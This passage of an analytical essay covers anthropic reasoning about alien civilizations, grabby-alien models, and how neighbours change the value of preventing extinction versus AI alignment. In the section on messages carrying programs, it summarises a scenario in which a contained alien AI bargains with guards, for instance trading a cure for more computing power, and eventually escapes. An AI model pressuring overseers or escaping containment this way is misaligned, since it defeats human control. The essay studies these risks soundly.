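More generally, SIA raises the estimated density of expanding civilizations to roughly the highest value consistent with an empty sky. Finnveden's full calculation used a continuous range of rates and estimates of when Earth-like planets formed, and assumed that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. About 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets are old enough and near enough that an expanding civilization from any of them could have reached us by now. After both updates, the median estimate was that one such planet in 2.6 × 10¹⁶ produces an intergalactic civilization.

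At that density, we would have plenty of competition. In expectation, other civilizations will already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe when ships from Earth arrive. If we never went, others would eventually reach around 70% of the remaining 5%, and the other 30% of it would stay empty. The main simulation put the 70% figure at 64%, and the variations ranged from roughly 50% to 80%. The 5% average depends heavily on the cases where expanding civilizations are rare. At the median rate, Earth's ships would arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they could reach.

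The speed of travel hardly affects these shares, provided that probes can keep up their speed. If probes were ten times faster, expanders from a thousand times as much space could have reached us by now, so the empty sky would imply that expanders are a thousand times rarer. But each would also cover a thousand times the volume, so the shares would stay about the same. Whether intergalactic travel is possible at all matters much more.

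### Both rules in one model

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering in the long-term future. It combines the hard-steps power law with grabby expansion and lets eight quantities vary. Four describe how civilizations evolve: the number of hard steps, their difficulty, the length of any ordinary delays, and the chance of clearing hurdles that a planet can attempt only once. The other four are the longest time any planet stays habitable, how hospitable the early universe was, the share of civilizations that become grabby, and the speed at which they spread.

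In the model, a civilization is like ours if it appears 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will stay habitable for another billion, and sees no grabby civilizations. For a given possible world, let A be the number of civilizations like ours and B the number that ever reach our stage. SIA multiplies the world's prior probability by A. SSA multiplies it by A/B if the reference class contains observers at our stage but none in grabby civilizations. If the class includes all observers, the denominator is much larger and grows with how much space grabby civilizations fill.

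These are the resulting chances that we are alone in the observable universe, for three sets of assumptions about how easily civilizations evolve:

| Rule | Evolution hard | Middle | Evolution easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, observers at our stage | 92% | 85% | 64% |
| SSA, all observers | 95% | 89% | 68% |

The middle prior gave roughly even odds that fewer than one civilization would arise in a volume the size of the observable universe. The SIA result confirms Finnveden's conclusion that we should expect to have neighbours. This result barely depends on the prior, because a world with no neighbours has so few civilizations like ours that SIA gives it almost no weight.

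SSA moved Claude's estimate in the opposite direction, down to 54%, but one result is about being alone in the Milky Way and the other is about the whole observable universe. Claude also allowed a 15% chance of a barrier that stops every civilization from spreading. We would be fairly typical in a universe full of small civilizations that stay at home, so SSA raised the chance that others exist but never left home from 16% to 45%. The Center on Long-Term Risk assumed that at least 1% of civilizations become grabby, which rules out a universal barrier.

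### Does being typical require grabby neighbours?

Hanson and colleagues compared us with all civilizations at our stage, so they were implicitly using SSA with the narrower reference class. They inferred that grabby civilizations exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk used the same rule and reference class but found that we are probably alone.

The disagreement is about what would make humanity typical. In Hanson and colleagues' explanation, long-lived planets could produce civilizations far into the future, but grabby civilizations take the space first. This only partly solves the problem. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations prevented new ones from arising after 20 billion. A planet around a long-lived star could then have had 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, its chance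 would be 3⁶, or 729, times Earth's, so most civilizations would still come from planets unlike ours. If no planet stays habitable for much longer than Earth, our early date and our short-lived star are both unsurprising, even if grabby civilizations set no deadline.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also objects that Hanson and colleagues changed reference class partway through their argument. They argued for several hard steps from the time left on Earth, which amounts to comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long. They then argued that we are early by comparing us with civilizations on all planets. If we consider only Earth-like planets throughout, several hard steps fit the evidence well, but we aren't especially early, because star formation is winding down and civilizations on such planets will all appear within the next 50 billion years or so. If we consider all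 planets throughout, and some stay habitable for a very long time, our early date is evidence against many hard steps. This objection is less damaging than the one about typicality, since the biology of particular steps could still give us reason to think several were hard.

The SSA result therefore depends on whether red dwarfs and other long-lived stars can host advanced life. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that anyone certain they can should expect grabby civilizations in our future, but its own runs support this less firmly. When the longest habitable period is at least 30 billion years and the priors on the other quantities are flat, SSA still gives a 59% chance that we are alone. This falls to 40% if we drop the assumption that we would see any grabby civilization whose light has reached us, and assume only that we are outside grabby territory. Kipping's case against red dwarfs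 isn't independent support for the conclusion that we are alone, because it also starts from the fact that we orbit a yellow star. Direct evidence about the planets of red dwarfs would be more useful.

Another difficulty with SSA is deciding who belongs in the reference class. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, points out that if grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should live in them, and we don't. The reasoning that rules out observers around red dwarfs would then rule out grabby observers too. Hanson and colleagues can exclude grabby observers from the class, but if the justification is that we know we aren't among them, we could exclude red-dwarf observers for the same reason, and then our early date needs no explanation. Alternatively, expanders could be machines with no conscious observers among them, which would preserve the argument for a deadline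 but imply a much bleaker universe.

### What SIA implies about survival and speed

SIA avoids the reference-class problem, but it has uncomfortable implications of its own. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, work out what it implies about our chances of ever expanding. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations at our stage arise in empty space, q the fraction of them that go on to expand, and v the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of civilizations that find themselves where we are today is proportional to γe^(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. Since γ could be almost anything, Olson and Ord give each order of magnitude the same prior weight, which makes its density proportional to 1/γ. Adding up over all values of γ gives

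∫ (1/γ) · γ · e^(−γqv³s) dγ = 1/(qv³s).

Under SIA, we therefore divide our prior for q by q and our prior for v by v³. Civilizations at our stage can be more numerous if few of them expand or if they expand slowly, because more empty space is left for newcomers. If you start out thinking that maximum speeds (v) of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely, you should be 99.9% sure of 0.1 after the update. If you start out thinking that the chance of a civilization like ours expanding (q) is equally likely to be 90% or 1%, you should end up 99% sure that it is 1%.

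Olson and Ord show that this pessimism applies to every independent hurdle that all civilizations face on the way to expansion, so it can't be limited to harmless ones such as a preference for staying at home. But it doesn't make a misaligned AI that settles space more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which gets the same result for q, counts AIs as expanders even if they destroyed their makers before spreading, so SIA lowers the probability of both aligned and misaligned expansion. It raises the probability that a civilization goes extinct without a successor, or survives but never leaves home.

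Sandberg and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from seeing no aliens. Without SIA, this observation mainly lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor, how often life begins. In their strongest update, the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median estimate of how long civilizations last hardly changes. On their view, the unlikely step is probably behind us, and seeing no aliens is very little evidence about whether we will go extinct.

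Searches of the sky can undo SIA's effect on speed. If a survey would have detected a fraction F of the expanders whose light has reached us, and it finds none, the divisor v³ becomes v³ + F(1 − v³). For the two speeds above, a survey with F = 0.1 reduces the probability of the slower one from 99.9% to 88%, and a perfect survey returns it to 50%. Olson and Ord leave open the value of F for existing data. No survey changes the estimate for q, which rises again only if we succeed in expanding.

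They treat the prediction about speed as a test of SIA. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars, aimed for 20% of the speed of light. If engineers find that much higher speeds are practical, something is wrong with SIA or with the model of expansion, and the gloomy prediction about survival loses its support.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment of Bostrom's. Physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe down to two, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that would settle the matter when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Even if they ran it and the result favoured the smaller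 universe by a million to one, the philosopher should still favour the larger one by a million to one. It seems absurd that anyone could know this just by thinking about it.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is nevertheless better than SSA, and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. This is worth taking seriously partly because the reasoning seems sound in small cases. If the machine with the hundred rooms runs many times, and everyone who wakes up bets on tails, about 99% of the bets win. Critics can reply that this betting argument doesn't carry over to the universe, which isn't run many times.

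SSA has a presumptuous philosopher problem too. Suppose a fair coin, not yet tossed, will decide whether humanity dies out or goes on to have a trillion times as many people. If the reference class includes future people, our early place in history is much less surprising if the coin will land on extinction. An SSA philosopher should then be almost certain of extinction even though the coin is fair, which is at least as strange as Bostrom's case. Similarly, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, SSA favours the slowest possible expansion when the class includes all observers, because slow expanders create fewer observers unlike us.

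SIA also changes the expected number of civilizations less than the thought experiment suggests. If p is the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilization, SIA changes its expected value from E[p] to E[p²]/E[p]. For the distributions that Sandberg and colleagues use for life and intelligence, it rises from about 7% to 50%, before we take the empty sky into account. The increase is only sevenfold because their prior already included a good chance that life starts on most habitable planets. But SIA nearly eliminates the possibility that civilizations are so rare that we are alone.

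A theory can also imply many observers like us without implying many aliens. For example, SIA strongly favors a theory on which planets exactly like Earth always produce people and other planets never produce anyone. We have to reject that theory for being contrived. If the universe is infinite, every hypothesis may imply infinitely many observers like us, in which case multiplying by their number is meaningless. The usual remedy is to compare the density of such observers in a very large finite region, which is reasonable but requires an extra assumption.

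### From probabilities to wagers

Someone with a non-causal decision theory can act without settling which rule is right. If there are many exact copies of you, they will all choose as you do. You can keep your prior over possible worlds and ask how much your choice would accomplish in each, counting what all the copies do. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory works this way. The result is a *wager*, in which you should act as if you were in the world where your choices matter most, even if you don't think that world is especially likely.

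What matters most depends on your ethics. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the lonely world, one civilization like ours settles 10 units of space and nobody else settles any. In the crowded world, 1,000 civilizations like ours settle 1 unit each, and other civilizations settle 9,000 more in total. Every unit has the same number of people, and they are equally well off. You and your copies can make a choice that raises welfare by 1% in the space your civilizations settle.

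A total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of welfare, gains 1% of 10 units in the lonely world and 1% of 1,000 in the crowded one, so the crowded world counts a hundred times as much. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per person, raises the average by 1% in the lonely world, where your civilization is the whole population. In the crowded world, you and your copies are only a tenth of the population, so the average rises by 0.1% and the lonely world counts ten times as much.

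The Center on Long-Term Risk does this calculation with its full model. A total utilitarian weights each world by its prior probability, the number of copies in civilizations that become grabby, and the space each of those civilizations gets. On all three priors, this puts 0.2% of the weight on the possibility that we are alone in the observable universe. An average utilitarian also divides by the space that all grabby civilizations fill, which puts 89% of the weight on that possibility on the middle prior. As with SSA, the average utilitarian's result depends on whether long-lived stars can host advanced life. Trade or conflict between grabby civilizations could change either wager.

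For total utilitarians, the wager leads to the same conclusion as SIA that others exist, but it largely removes SIA's pessimism about survival. Copies whose civilizations never expand have little effect on the far future, so the weight includes the fraction that do expand, which cancels the division by q. Two example worlds from the Center on Long-Term Risk's simulations show the difference. In one that scores highly on likelihood, only 2.5% of civilizations at our stage become grabby, about 7,000 of them arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get 0.1% of the space within its reach. In one that scores highly as a wager, 90% become grabby, only about 150 arise in the same volume, and one from Earth would get 31%. A total utilitarian who reasons this way should expect neighbours, but should plan mainly for worlds where they leave us a good deal of room.

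## What could contact do, during the AI transition or billions of years after it?

The effect of meeting another civilization depends heavily on when it happens. In the near case, a signal, message or probe reaches us before or while people build superintelligence. Nobody on Earth could then compete with a much older machine, and contact could change which of the three outcomes Earth gets. In the late case, something from Earth has spread through space and meets another civilization, probably hundreds of millions of years from now. That is too late to change who controls Earth, but it could still change how much the outcome is worth.

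### Why the sender would probably be a machine

The astronomer Martin Rees argues in The Conversation's *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological* that we would be very unlikely to detect another civilization while it was still biological. Technological civilization on Earth is a few thousand years old at most, and Rees gave it perhaps one or two more centuries before AI overtakes people, which now looks slow. The machines could then last for billions of years. Suppose the biological phase lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion. Even if only one civilization in a thousand ever moves from the first phase to the second, machine civilizations would outnumber biological ones by about a hundred to one at any moment.

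The philosopher Susan Schneider also argues that advanced aliens would probably be machines, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*. Skull size and metabolism limit brains, while an AI could keep adding hardware and would be far more durable. The historian Steven Dick has argued that any culture able to improve its own intelligence will eventually do so, which would also lead to machines. Schneider adds that the debate about whether people can control AI bears on how aliens would treat us, because an alien AI might still pursue its makers' values or might have escaped their control long ago.

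The argument is about which beings exist, but machines may not broadcast as readily as living things. Rees expects a successful search to pick up a by-product of some vast machine, or even a malfunction, which we probably couldn't decode.

### Messages that carry programs

The danger of a message we could decode would depend partly on whether we needed a computer to read it. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, begin with a string of 1,902,341 bits that forms a picture when arranged correctly. People could print it and study it on paper, so it could do harm only through its meaning, such as by causing panic with a threat. The sender would probably compress a long technical message, and the instructions for unpacking it would be a program with far too many steps to carry out by hand, so anyone who wanted to read the message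 would have to run alien code.

The extreme case is a message that contains an AI, with an offer to learn our language and answer our questions. Hippke and Learned imagine a government running it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. Running it would be pointless unless it could talk to people. It could offer them a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, and a guard with a dying child might accept much worse terms. Hippke and Learned conclude that if it always has some chance of escaping, it will eventually get out. With a 1% chance each year, it would have a 63% chance of escaping within a century. But their conclusion assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall too quickly. If the guards learned enough to halve it every year, the chance of the AI ever escaping would be only about 2%.

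Hippke and Learned nevertheless encourage people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, is more worried. A program would spread if it got each civilization that ran it to rebroadcast it, so Turchin expects such messages to outnumber all others, as spam does in email. This requires each takeover to lead to at least one more on average, which won't happen if civilizations are so sparse that most broadcasts never reach a listener.

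Turchin thinks we are vulnerable only between building computers and having our own advanced AI, roughly the first half of this century. Our own AI would protect us only if it was on our side and capable enough to recognize the danger. Until then, AI may make mistakes more likely. Garrett (2026) points out in *Beyond the Beacon* that language models might decode part of a message quickly, which would increase the pressure to act on it. Models trained on human language and images might also produce a fluent interpretation that has little to do with the signal.

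A takeover by an alien AI wouldn't necessarily be worse than what we would otherwise get. Suppose running the program guarantees a takeover, and the alien AI would create a fraction k of the value of aligned expansion. If we don't run it, we get aligned expansion with probability p, and otherwise misaligned expansion, worth m on the same scale. Running it is better if k > p + (1 − p)m. If p is 0.5 and misaligned expansion has no value, k must exceed 0.5. An AI built by decent aliens might achieve that. But a selfish sender would make the same promises as a generous one, so we can learn little about k from the offer itself.

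### How likely is this in the next century?

Matthew Barnett estimated in 2022 a 0.1–0.2% chance that SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, will directly cause human extinction within 1,000 years. Barnett was about 99% confident that at least one of the arguments that SETI is safe is right, and put the chance of extinction at 10–20% if they are all wrong. Both inputs are guesses, and Barnett called the estimate highly non-robust.

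One argument for safety is that expanding civilizations may closely follow their own signals. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilization that spreads at a fraction v of the speed of light has already settled v³ of the volume its signals have reached. At half the speed of light, 87.5% of that volume could receive a message before any ships arrived. This falls to 27% at 90% of the speed of light and to 3% at 99%. A civilization with the power of a galaxy also seems able to make itself obvious to us if it wanted to, and none has. A sender might choose a signal that only a civilization with good computers would notice, but we have no independent reason to think any sender does.

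For the simulated world that best fits the evidence, the Center on Long-Term Risk's model gives a one in twenty million chance that light from a grabby civilization will reach us in the next hundred years. At the same rate, the chance over 1,000 years would be one in two million, thousands of times lower than Barnett's figure.

The two numbers cover different dangers. The smaller one is the chance that we will receive the first light from civilizations that visibly change the space they take, because the model assumes none is in view today. It excludes quiet civilizations that transmit but never expand, and expanders whose light already reaches us but whom astronomers haven't recognized. The Center considers these unrecognized expanders a likelier danger over the next thousand years.

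Machines already in the solar system are another exception. Turchin suggests that alien probes could lie dormant on or near Earth until we cross some threshold. If that threshold were advanced AI, the probes would act during the AI transition even if they had arrived a hundred million years ago. By contrast, a message equally likely to arrive at any time in the next billion years would have only a one in ten million chance of arriving this century. Rees thinks it is worth looking for alien traces in the solar system, but nobody has found any. Probes meant to prevent rivals could also have acted much more safely before humans had computers.

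### What the rules require

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026) is a voluntary code for how astronomers handle a detection. Under it, discoverers should first confirm the signal, ideally with independent observations by several organisations. They should then promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and produce a peer-reviewed report that includes the data and any information content. They should also store the data in at least two places. Nobody should reply until consultations have been held through the UN and other broadly representative bodies on whether to reply and what to say. The code doesn't cover people who send messages into space before anyone has detected a signal.

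*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) traces the rules back to 1989. The group that revised them treated them as a collective responsibility of the research community rather than asking institutions to sign. Governments and companies outside that community have not promised to follow them. Garrett, who led the revision, warns that some large companies have the computing power, AI and even the receiving equipment to pursue a signal by themselves. If they recovered a fragment useful for energy or computing, they might keep it secret.

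The code commits researchers to working with legal authorities on how to manage the spread of information, but it doesn't require a safety check before they publish a message's content. They might not even know at first that the signal had any content. Garrett notes that a simple radio tone could accompany a weaker signal that only later observations reveal, and that a well-compressed message can look like noise. In a simulation called A Sign in Space, thousands of volunteers extracted a mock alien signal within days but took another year to decode its image, a diagram of amino acids. By the time anyone understood a real message, copies of the data would probably be all over the world.

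Garrett argues that researchers should remain open because secrecy is riskier than disclosure, but suggests that confirming a signal and deciding what to do with its content may need to be separate decisions. Openness seems right for a strong, repeated signal, since anyone with suitable equipment could record it. If only one observatory received a message, and only once, Hippke and Learned think it might be possible to contain it. In that case, delaying publication could help.

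### When two domains meet

If something from Earth has spread for hundreds of millions of years before it meets a neighbour, mature AI will probably be running both sides, for the same reason that a message would probably come from a machine. The two sides could stop where they meet and keep what they have, and they could also trade. Suppose one wants as many happy minds as possible, and the other wants to compute as much mathematics as possible. If the second could do its computing inside happy minds using 1% more resources, the first could give it slightly more than that extra amount, and both would gain.

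The two sides could go further and merge, handing their space to a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals. Neither would then have to guard a border. They could also go to war, which might make the outcome worse than extinction. Suppose a misaligned AI from Earth would produce a value of 20, but its wars would destroy 30 that its neighbours would have produced. The universe would be better off by 10 if Earth's civilization had died out. An AI with good values would have more reason to avoid war, because it would also care about its neighbours' losses.

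### Does attack beat defence?

Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a civilization that wants to survive would hide and destroy any dangerous rivals it found. Competitors on Earth can learn to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. But if neither understands what the other is doing, one misreading can start endless reprisals. Cooperation also takes repeated communication, which would reveal where each side lives. Lane thinks AI makes it more dangerous to wait before attacking. If aliens 100 light years away picked up our signals from the 2020s, they couldn't know what we would have built by the time they could respond. Even one civilization that reasoned this way would make the galaxy dangerous for everyone else.

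This is mainly a reason to attack young civilizations that live on one planet. It is a much weaker reason to attack a domain of thousands of galaxies, which would be hard to hide and which no single strike could destroy. Lane expects advanced civilizations to want information more than matter, and therefore not to settle widely. But if even a few do, Olson's point applies, and they end up with nearly everything. Turchin notes that if a civilization's probes already travel at the maximum speed, its weapons can't reach a target any sooner. Turchin also cites Korhonen, who applied the theory of nuclear deterrence to interstellar war in 2013 and found war unlikely.

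Physics gives both attackers and defenders advantages. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram of a projectile carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT, so fixed targets are very vulnerable. But an attacker 1,000 light years away sees its target as it was 1,000 years ago, and its projectiles take another 1,111 years to arrive. Its targeting information will be more than 2,100 years old on impact, which is good enough to hit a planet but not defences that move. Defenders can also use the matter and energy around them, while an invader has to bring its own or capture some. Defenders who are losing can destroy whatever the invader came for.

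Destroying things at these distances therefore looks easier than taking them. An AI that wanted more space would often do better to accept a border, but one that mainly wanted to eliminate rivals might still attack. We can't be confident in either prediction, because nobody knows what weapons and defences will be possible after hundreds of millions of years of development.

Turchin suggests that expanding early might protect us, because a wave of settlement from Earth would use up the resources that an alien wave needs. But starting slightly sooner hardly moves the border. If two civilizations spread at the same speed v, and one starts a time T later, their meeting point moves towards the late starter by vT/2. At half the speed of light, a delay of 1,000 years moves it by 250 light years, while neighbours may be hundreds of millions of light years apart. Speed matters far more. If both started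 together, and one travelled at 80% of the speed of light and the other at 50%, the faster one would get 62% of the distance between them. Competition with aliens is therefore a poor reason to rush the development of AI, though it is a good reason to build fast ships.

### How war and trade change the wager

War and trade also affect which possible worlds we should plan for. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's wager, total utilitarians plan mainly for worlds with neighbours because more copies of us can act there. The Center uses a toy model of conflict to show how this could change. With probability P, all the grabby civilizations within reach fight for everything. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to the volume it holds. The winner gets all the space it could have reached if it had been alone, and the others lose everything. If a civilization holds a volume V, the contestants hold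 T in total, and the winner gets M, the volume it can expect is

(1 − P)·V + P·(V/T)·M.

On average, civilizations lose volume by fighting whenever T is larger than M. In the earlier example, one civilization like ours gets 10 units of space in a lonely world, while in a crowded world 1,000 get 1 unit each and others hold 9,000. In peace, the crowded world counts a hundred times as much for a total utilitarian. If all 10,000 units were at stake in one war and the winner got only 10, each civilization of our size would get a thousandth of a unit on average. The lonely world would then count for more if P was above about 99%. If only 20 units were at stake in each war and the winner still got 10, certain war would only halve the weight of the crowded world.

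The Center concludes that total utilitarians should act as if they had no neighbours if they think conflict is likely enough. In this example, conflict would have to be both nearly certain and extremely wasteful. The model also assumes that our choices matter equally in peace and war. If we could make war less likely, the crowded world would matter to our decisions again. With all 10,000 units at stake, reducing P by one percentage point would gain you and your copies about 10 units, as much as raising welfare by 1% across all your space in a peaceful crowded world.

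Average utilitarians start with the opposite wager, giving the lonely world ten times as much weight. In the Center's model, a civilization can trade with its neighbours so that they improve the lives of people in their space, and does so whenever this takes fewer resources than achieving the same gain at home. If trade made each unit of its own resources as useful as ten, the two worlds would count equally. If trade helped more than that, average utilitarians should plan for neighbours too. That would require many neighbours who could improve lives with very few resources, like the AI that can do its mathematics inside happy minds using 1% more resources. For total utilitarians, trade adds to the weight that crowded worlds already have.

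### Can choices made now last that long?

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that today's decisions could affect even these far-off meetings, because humanity will probably hand control of the future to an AGI, deliberately or by accident. That AI's values, decision theory and commitments might then stay fixed. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes research on how to design AI systems that avoid conflicts which leave everyone worse off.

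A commitment an AI makes in its first years could cause a war much later. Suppose two AIs both claim a region worth 100, and each committed itself long ago to fight for any disputed region unless it got at least 60%. The commitment would have won a larger share from a neighbour that was willing to give way. But they can't both get 60%, so they fight. If the war destroys half the region's value and each has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 25, whereas an equal split would have given each 50.

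An AI's values affect whether it cares about its neighbours' losses and whether it has anything to trade. Its decision theory affects how it responds to threats, and so whether anyone gains by threatening it. One idea in Clifton's agenda is to give an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing the destruction of some worthless object, and have it take that goal as seriously as the things its makers care about. Others could then threaten the object instead of people, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat.

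Early mistakes might not last, because later generations, or the AI itself, would have hundreds of millions of years to correct them. A feature with only a 1% chance of changing every million years would have less than a 1% chance of surviving for 500 million. Machines that check their copies against each other might preserve it much better, but only if they wanted to keep it. An AI would probably revise a military strategy that worked badly, since that would help it achieve its goals. It would have less reason to revise the goals themselves, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had.

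Commitments are harder to judge, because they influence others only if the AI can't easily abandon them. An AI could avoid making any until it had met its neighbours and learned what they wanted. Waiting would make it less likely to start a pointless war, but a neighbour that had already committed itself could demand the larger share.

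## If nothing from Earth settles space, who does, and how does that change the ranking?

If other expanding civilizations are as close as some of the models suggest, they would eventually settle much of the space that our extinction left free. The value of extinction without a successor should therefore include the value of whatever they did there.

If Earth's civilization never settles space, others may settle some of the space it would have settled. Let s, the *recovered share*, be that fraction. Let q be the value per unit of space when something from Earth settles it, and a the value per unit when others do. We set q to 1 for aligned expansion. Misaligned expansion scores its own q, and extinction without a successor scores s × a. We leave out space that others would settle in any case, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.

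Suppose others would recover 84% of the space and use it half as well as an aligned civilization would. If an aligned civilization using all of the space scores 1, extinction scores 0.84 × 0.5, or 0.42. A misaligned AI that used all of the space but created only 0.1 per unit would score 0.1, so its expansion would be worse than extinction.

| Assumptions | Aligned expansion | Misaligned expansion | Extinction without a successor |
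|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.84, a = 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| s = 0 (nobody else comes) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s = 0.84, a = −0.5 (others do harm) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| s = 0.84, a = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.084 |

Misaligned expansion is worse than extinction whenever q is less than s × a. Extinction is worse if nobody else would come, or if those who came would do more harm than good. It is also worse if the others would use space exactly as badly as the AI, since they would leave 16% of it empty. Aligned expansion ranks first unless s × a is greater than 1. With s at 0.84, the others would have to use space at least 19% better than an aligned civilization from Earth.

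Preventing extinction doesn't guarantee aligned expansion, however. Suppose that if humanity survives, the result is aligned expansion with probability p and misaligned expansion otherwise. Preventing extinction is then worth

p + (1 − p)q − s × a.

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, this is 0.55 in an empty universe but 0.13 with s = 0.84 and a = 0.5. In the second case, it would be negative if p were below about 0.36. The numbers are invented, but they show that the value of survival can depend on both the neighbours and our chance of solving alignment.

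### Where the 84% comes from

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché 2025) splits the calculation into two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis holds that we should make decisions as if other civilizations would eventually take most of the space that ours would have taken, so s is high. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis holds that they would get about as much value from each unit of that space as we would, so a is close to the average value of expansion from Earth. If both are true, it makes little difference to the long-term future whether Earth ever produces a space-faring civilization. Riché calls this claim the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis.

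Riché's best guess for s is 84% and the conservative estimate is 64%, both taken from existing models. The 64% comes from Finnveden's main simulation, so Riché counts 36% as lost. Finnveden's summary gives 30% instead, which seems to be a rounded judgement across several versions of the simulation. Finnveden doesn't explain the difference, but SIA favours the versions in which Earth-like planets form later, and in the most extreme of these, others recover 81%.

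The 84% comes from Tristan Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk. One of its charts shows how much weight a total utilitarian should give to worlds according to the share of our space that would otherwise stay empty. Riché estimated the average empty share by eye at about 18%, then measured areas on the chart in pixels and got 16%, leaving 84%. The method is rough, but its error is probably small compared with the uncertainty about how often civilizations arise. Weighting worlds only by how many copies of us they contain, regardless of how much space each copy's civilization gets, raises the recovered share to 90%.

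### Why the decision theory matters

In the lonely world from earlier, one civilization like ours gets 10 units of space, while in the crowded world 1,000 such civilizations get 1 unit each. Suppose nobody else would settle the lonely civilization's space if it failed to, but neighbours would settle the whole unit of any crowded civilization that failed.

A causal decision theorist who doesn't use SIA considers only what our own civilization would settle, which is 10 units in the lonely world or 1 in the crowded one. The two worlds are equally likely, so others would recover 1 unit out of every 11, or 9%. If your choice also counts for your exact copies, the physical facts are the same, but 1,000 units are at stake in the crowded world and 10 in the lonely one. Others would then recover 1,000 units out of every 1,010, or 99%.

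For this reason, the first hypothesis mostly fails when Riché leaves out the copies. The recovered share is then at most 1% with Finnveden's prior and at most 50% with the Center's, because these priors put 99% and 50% of their weight, respectively, on worlds with few or no competitors within reach. Riché later stated that the 84% reduction in the value of preventing extinction depends on evidential decision theory.

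A causal theorist can reach the same 99% as an evidential theorist by accepting SIA, which multiplies the probability of the crowded world by 1,000 before any decision is made. Finnveden's 64% can be read the same way. To reject the high figures, someone has to reject both SIA and the idea that our choices count for our copies. Being unsure how common civilizations are isn't enough, because even a small chance of a crowded universe gets a great deal of weight once we count the copies in it.

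Riché suggests people who are unsure which decision theory is right should also act on the high figure, because far more is at stake if their choices count for many copies. This assumes we can put the stakes of two decision theories on one scale and add them up. Riché admits this step isn't fully rigorous, and people who find causal theory much more plausible could reasonably refuse to let the number of copies decide how they act.

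The inference that extinction matters less is also weaker if our choices tell us something about what similar civilizations choose, not just exact copies of ours. Exact copies are probably too far apart to settle each other's space, so if they all die out, their neighbours can still replace them. But if our choices are also evidence about those neighbours, neglecting extinction here suggests that they neglect it too, and fewer of them will survive to settle the space. Riché expects links with similar civilizations to push the recovered share above 84%, since these links give crowded worlds even more weight. Riché also accepts that if such links account for most of our influence, work on preventing extinction still has an astronomical effect through what it implies about other civilizations.

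### Is preventing extinction worth 84% less?

Suppose aligned expansion is worth 1 per unit of space, misaligned expansion is worth 0, and a surviving Earth has an even chance of alignment, so expansion from Earth is worth 0.5 on average. If the universe is otherwise empty, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth half as much as shifting one percentage point from misaligned to aligned expansion. Now suppose that if Earth goes extinct, others settle 84% of the space it would have settled and create 0.5 per unit, the same as Earth's average. The value of preventing extinction then falls from 0.5 to 0.08, while the value of alignment is still 1.

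The 84% fall is relative to the value of preventing extinction in an empty universe, not relative to the value of alignment. In this example, preventing extinction is worth 50% less than alignment in an empty universe and 92% less if others would settle space. The fall is 84% only if a equals the average value of expansion from Earth. If a were 0.25, preventing extinction would lose 42% of its value, and if a were 1, preventing extinction would do harm. Riché's combined estimate uses a slightly lower value of a, 90% of Earth's average, which gives a fall of about 75%.

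Even if the 84% figure is correct, it isn't enough to decide where to spend money, because some risks may be much cheaper to reduce than others. In the example, for a dollar spent on preventing extinction to do as much good as a dollar spent on alignment, it has to shift the probability by twice as many percentage points if the universe is otherwise empty, and by 12.5 times as many if others would recover the space. Riché agreed with a commenter that the update lowers the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. A change that size could easily reverse the ranking of two projects of similar value, but not of two whose values differ a thousandfold.

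Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) concludes that people who care impartially about the long-term future should give less priority to nuclear and biological extinction risks. It also proposes that work on AI aim to increase the probability of alignment *given that* humanity creates a space-faring civilization, rather than the probability that both happen.

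The two targets can conflict. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 30 end in aligned expansion, 20 in misaligned expansion and 50 in extinction, and that a safety measure changes these numbers to 35, 45 and 20. Aligned futures become more common, but their share of the futures in which anything from Earth expands falls from 60% to 44%. Let aligned expansion be worth 1 and misaligned expansion q = 0.1. If the universe is otherwise empty, extinction is worth 0 and the measure raises the average value from 0.32 to 0.395. If extinction is worth 0.42 because others would settle the space, the measure lowers the average from 0.53 to 0.479.

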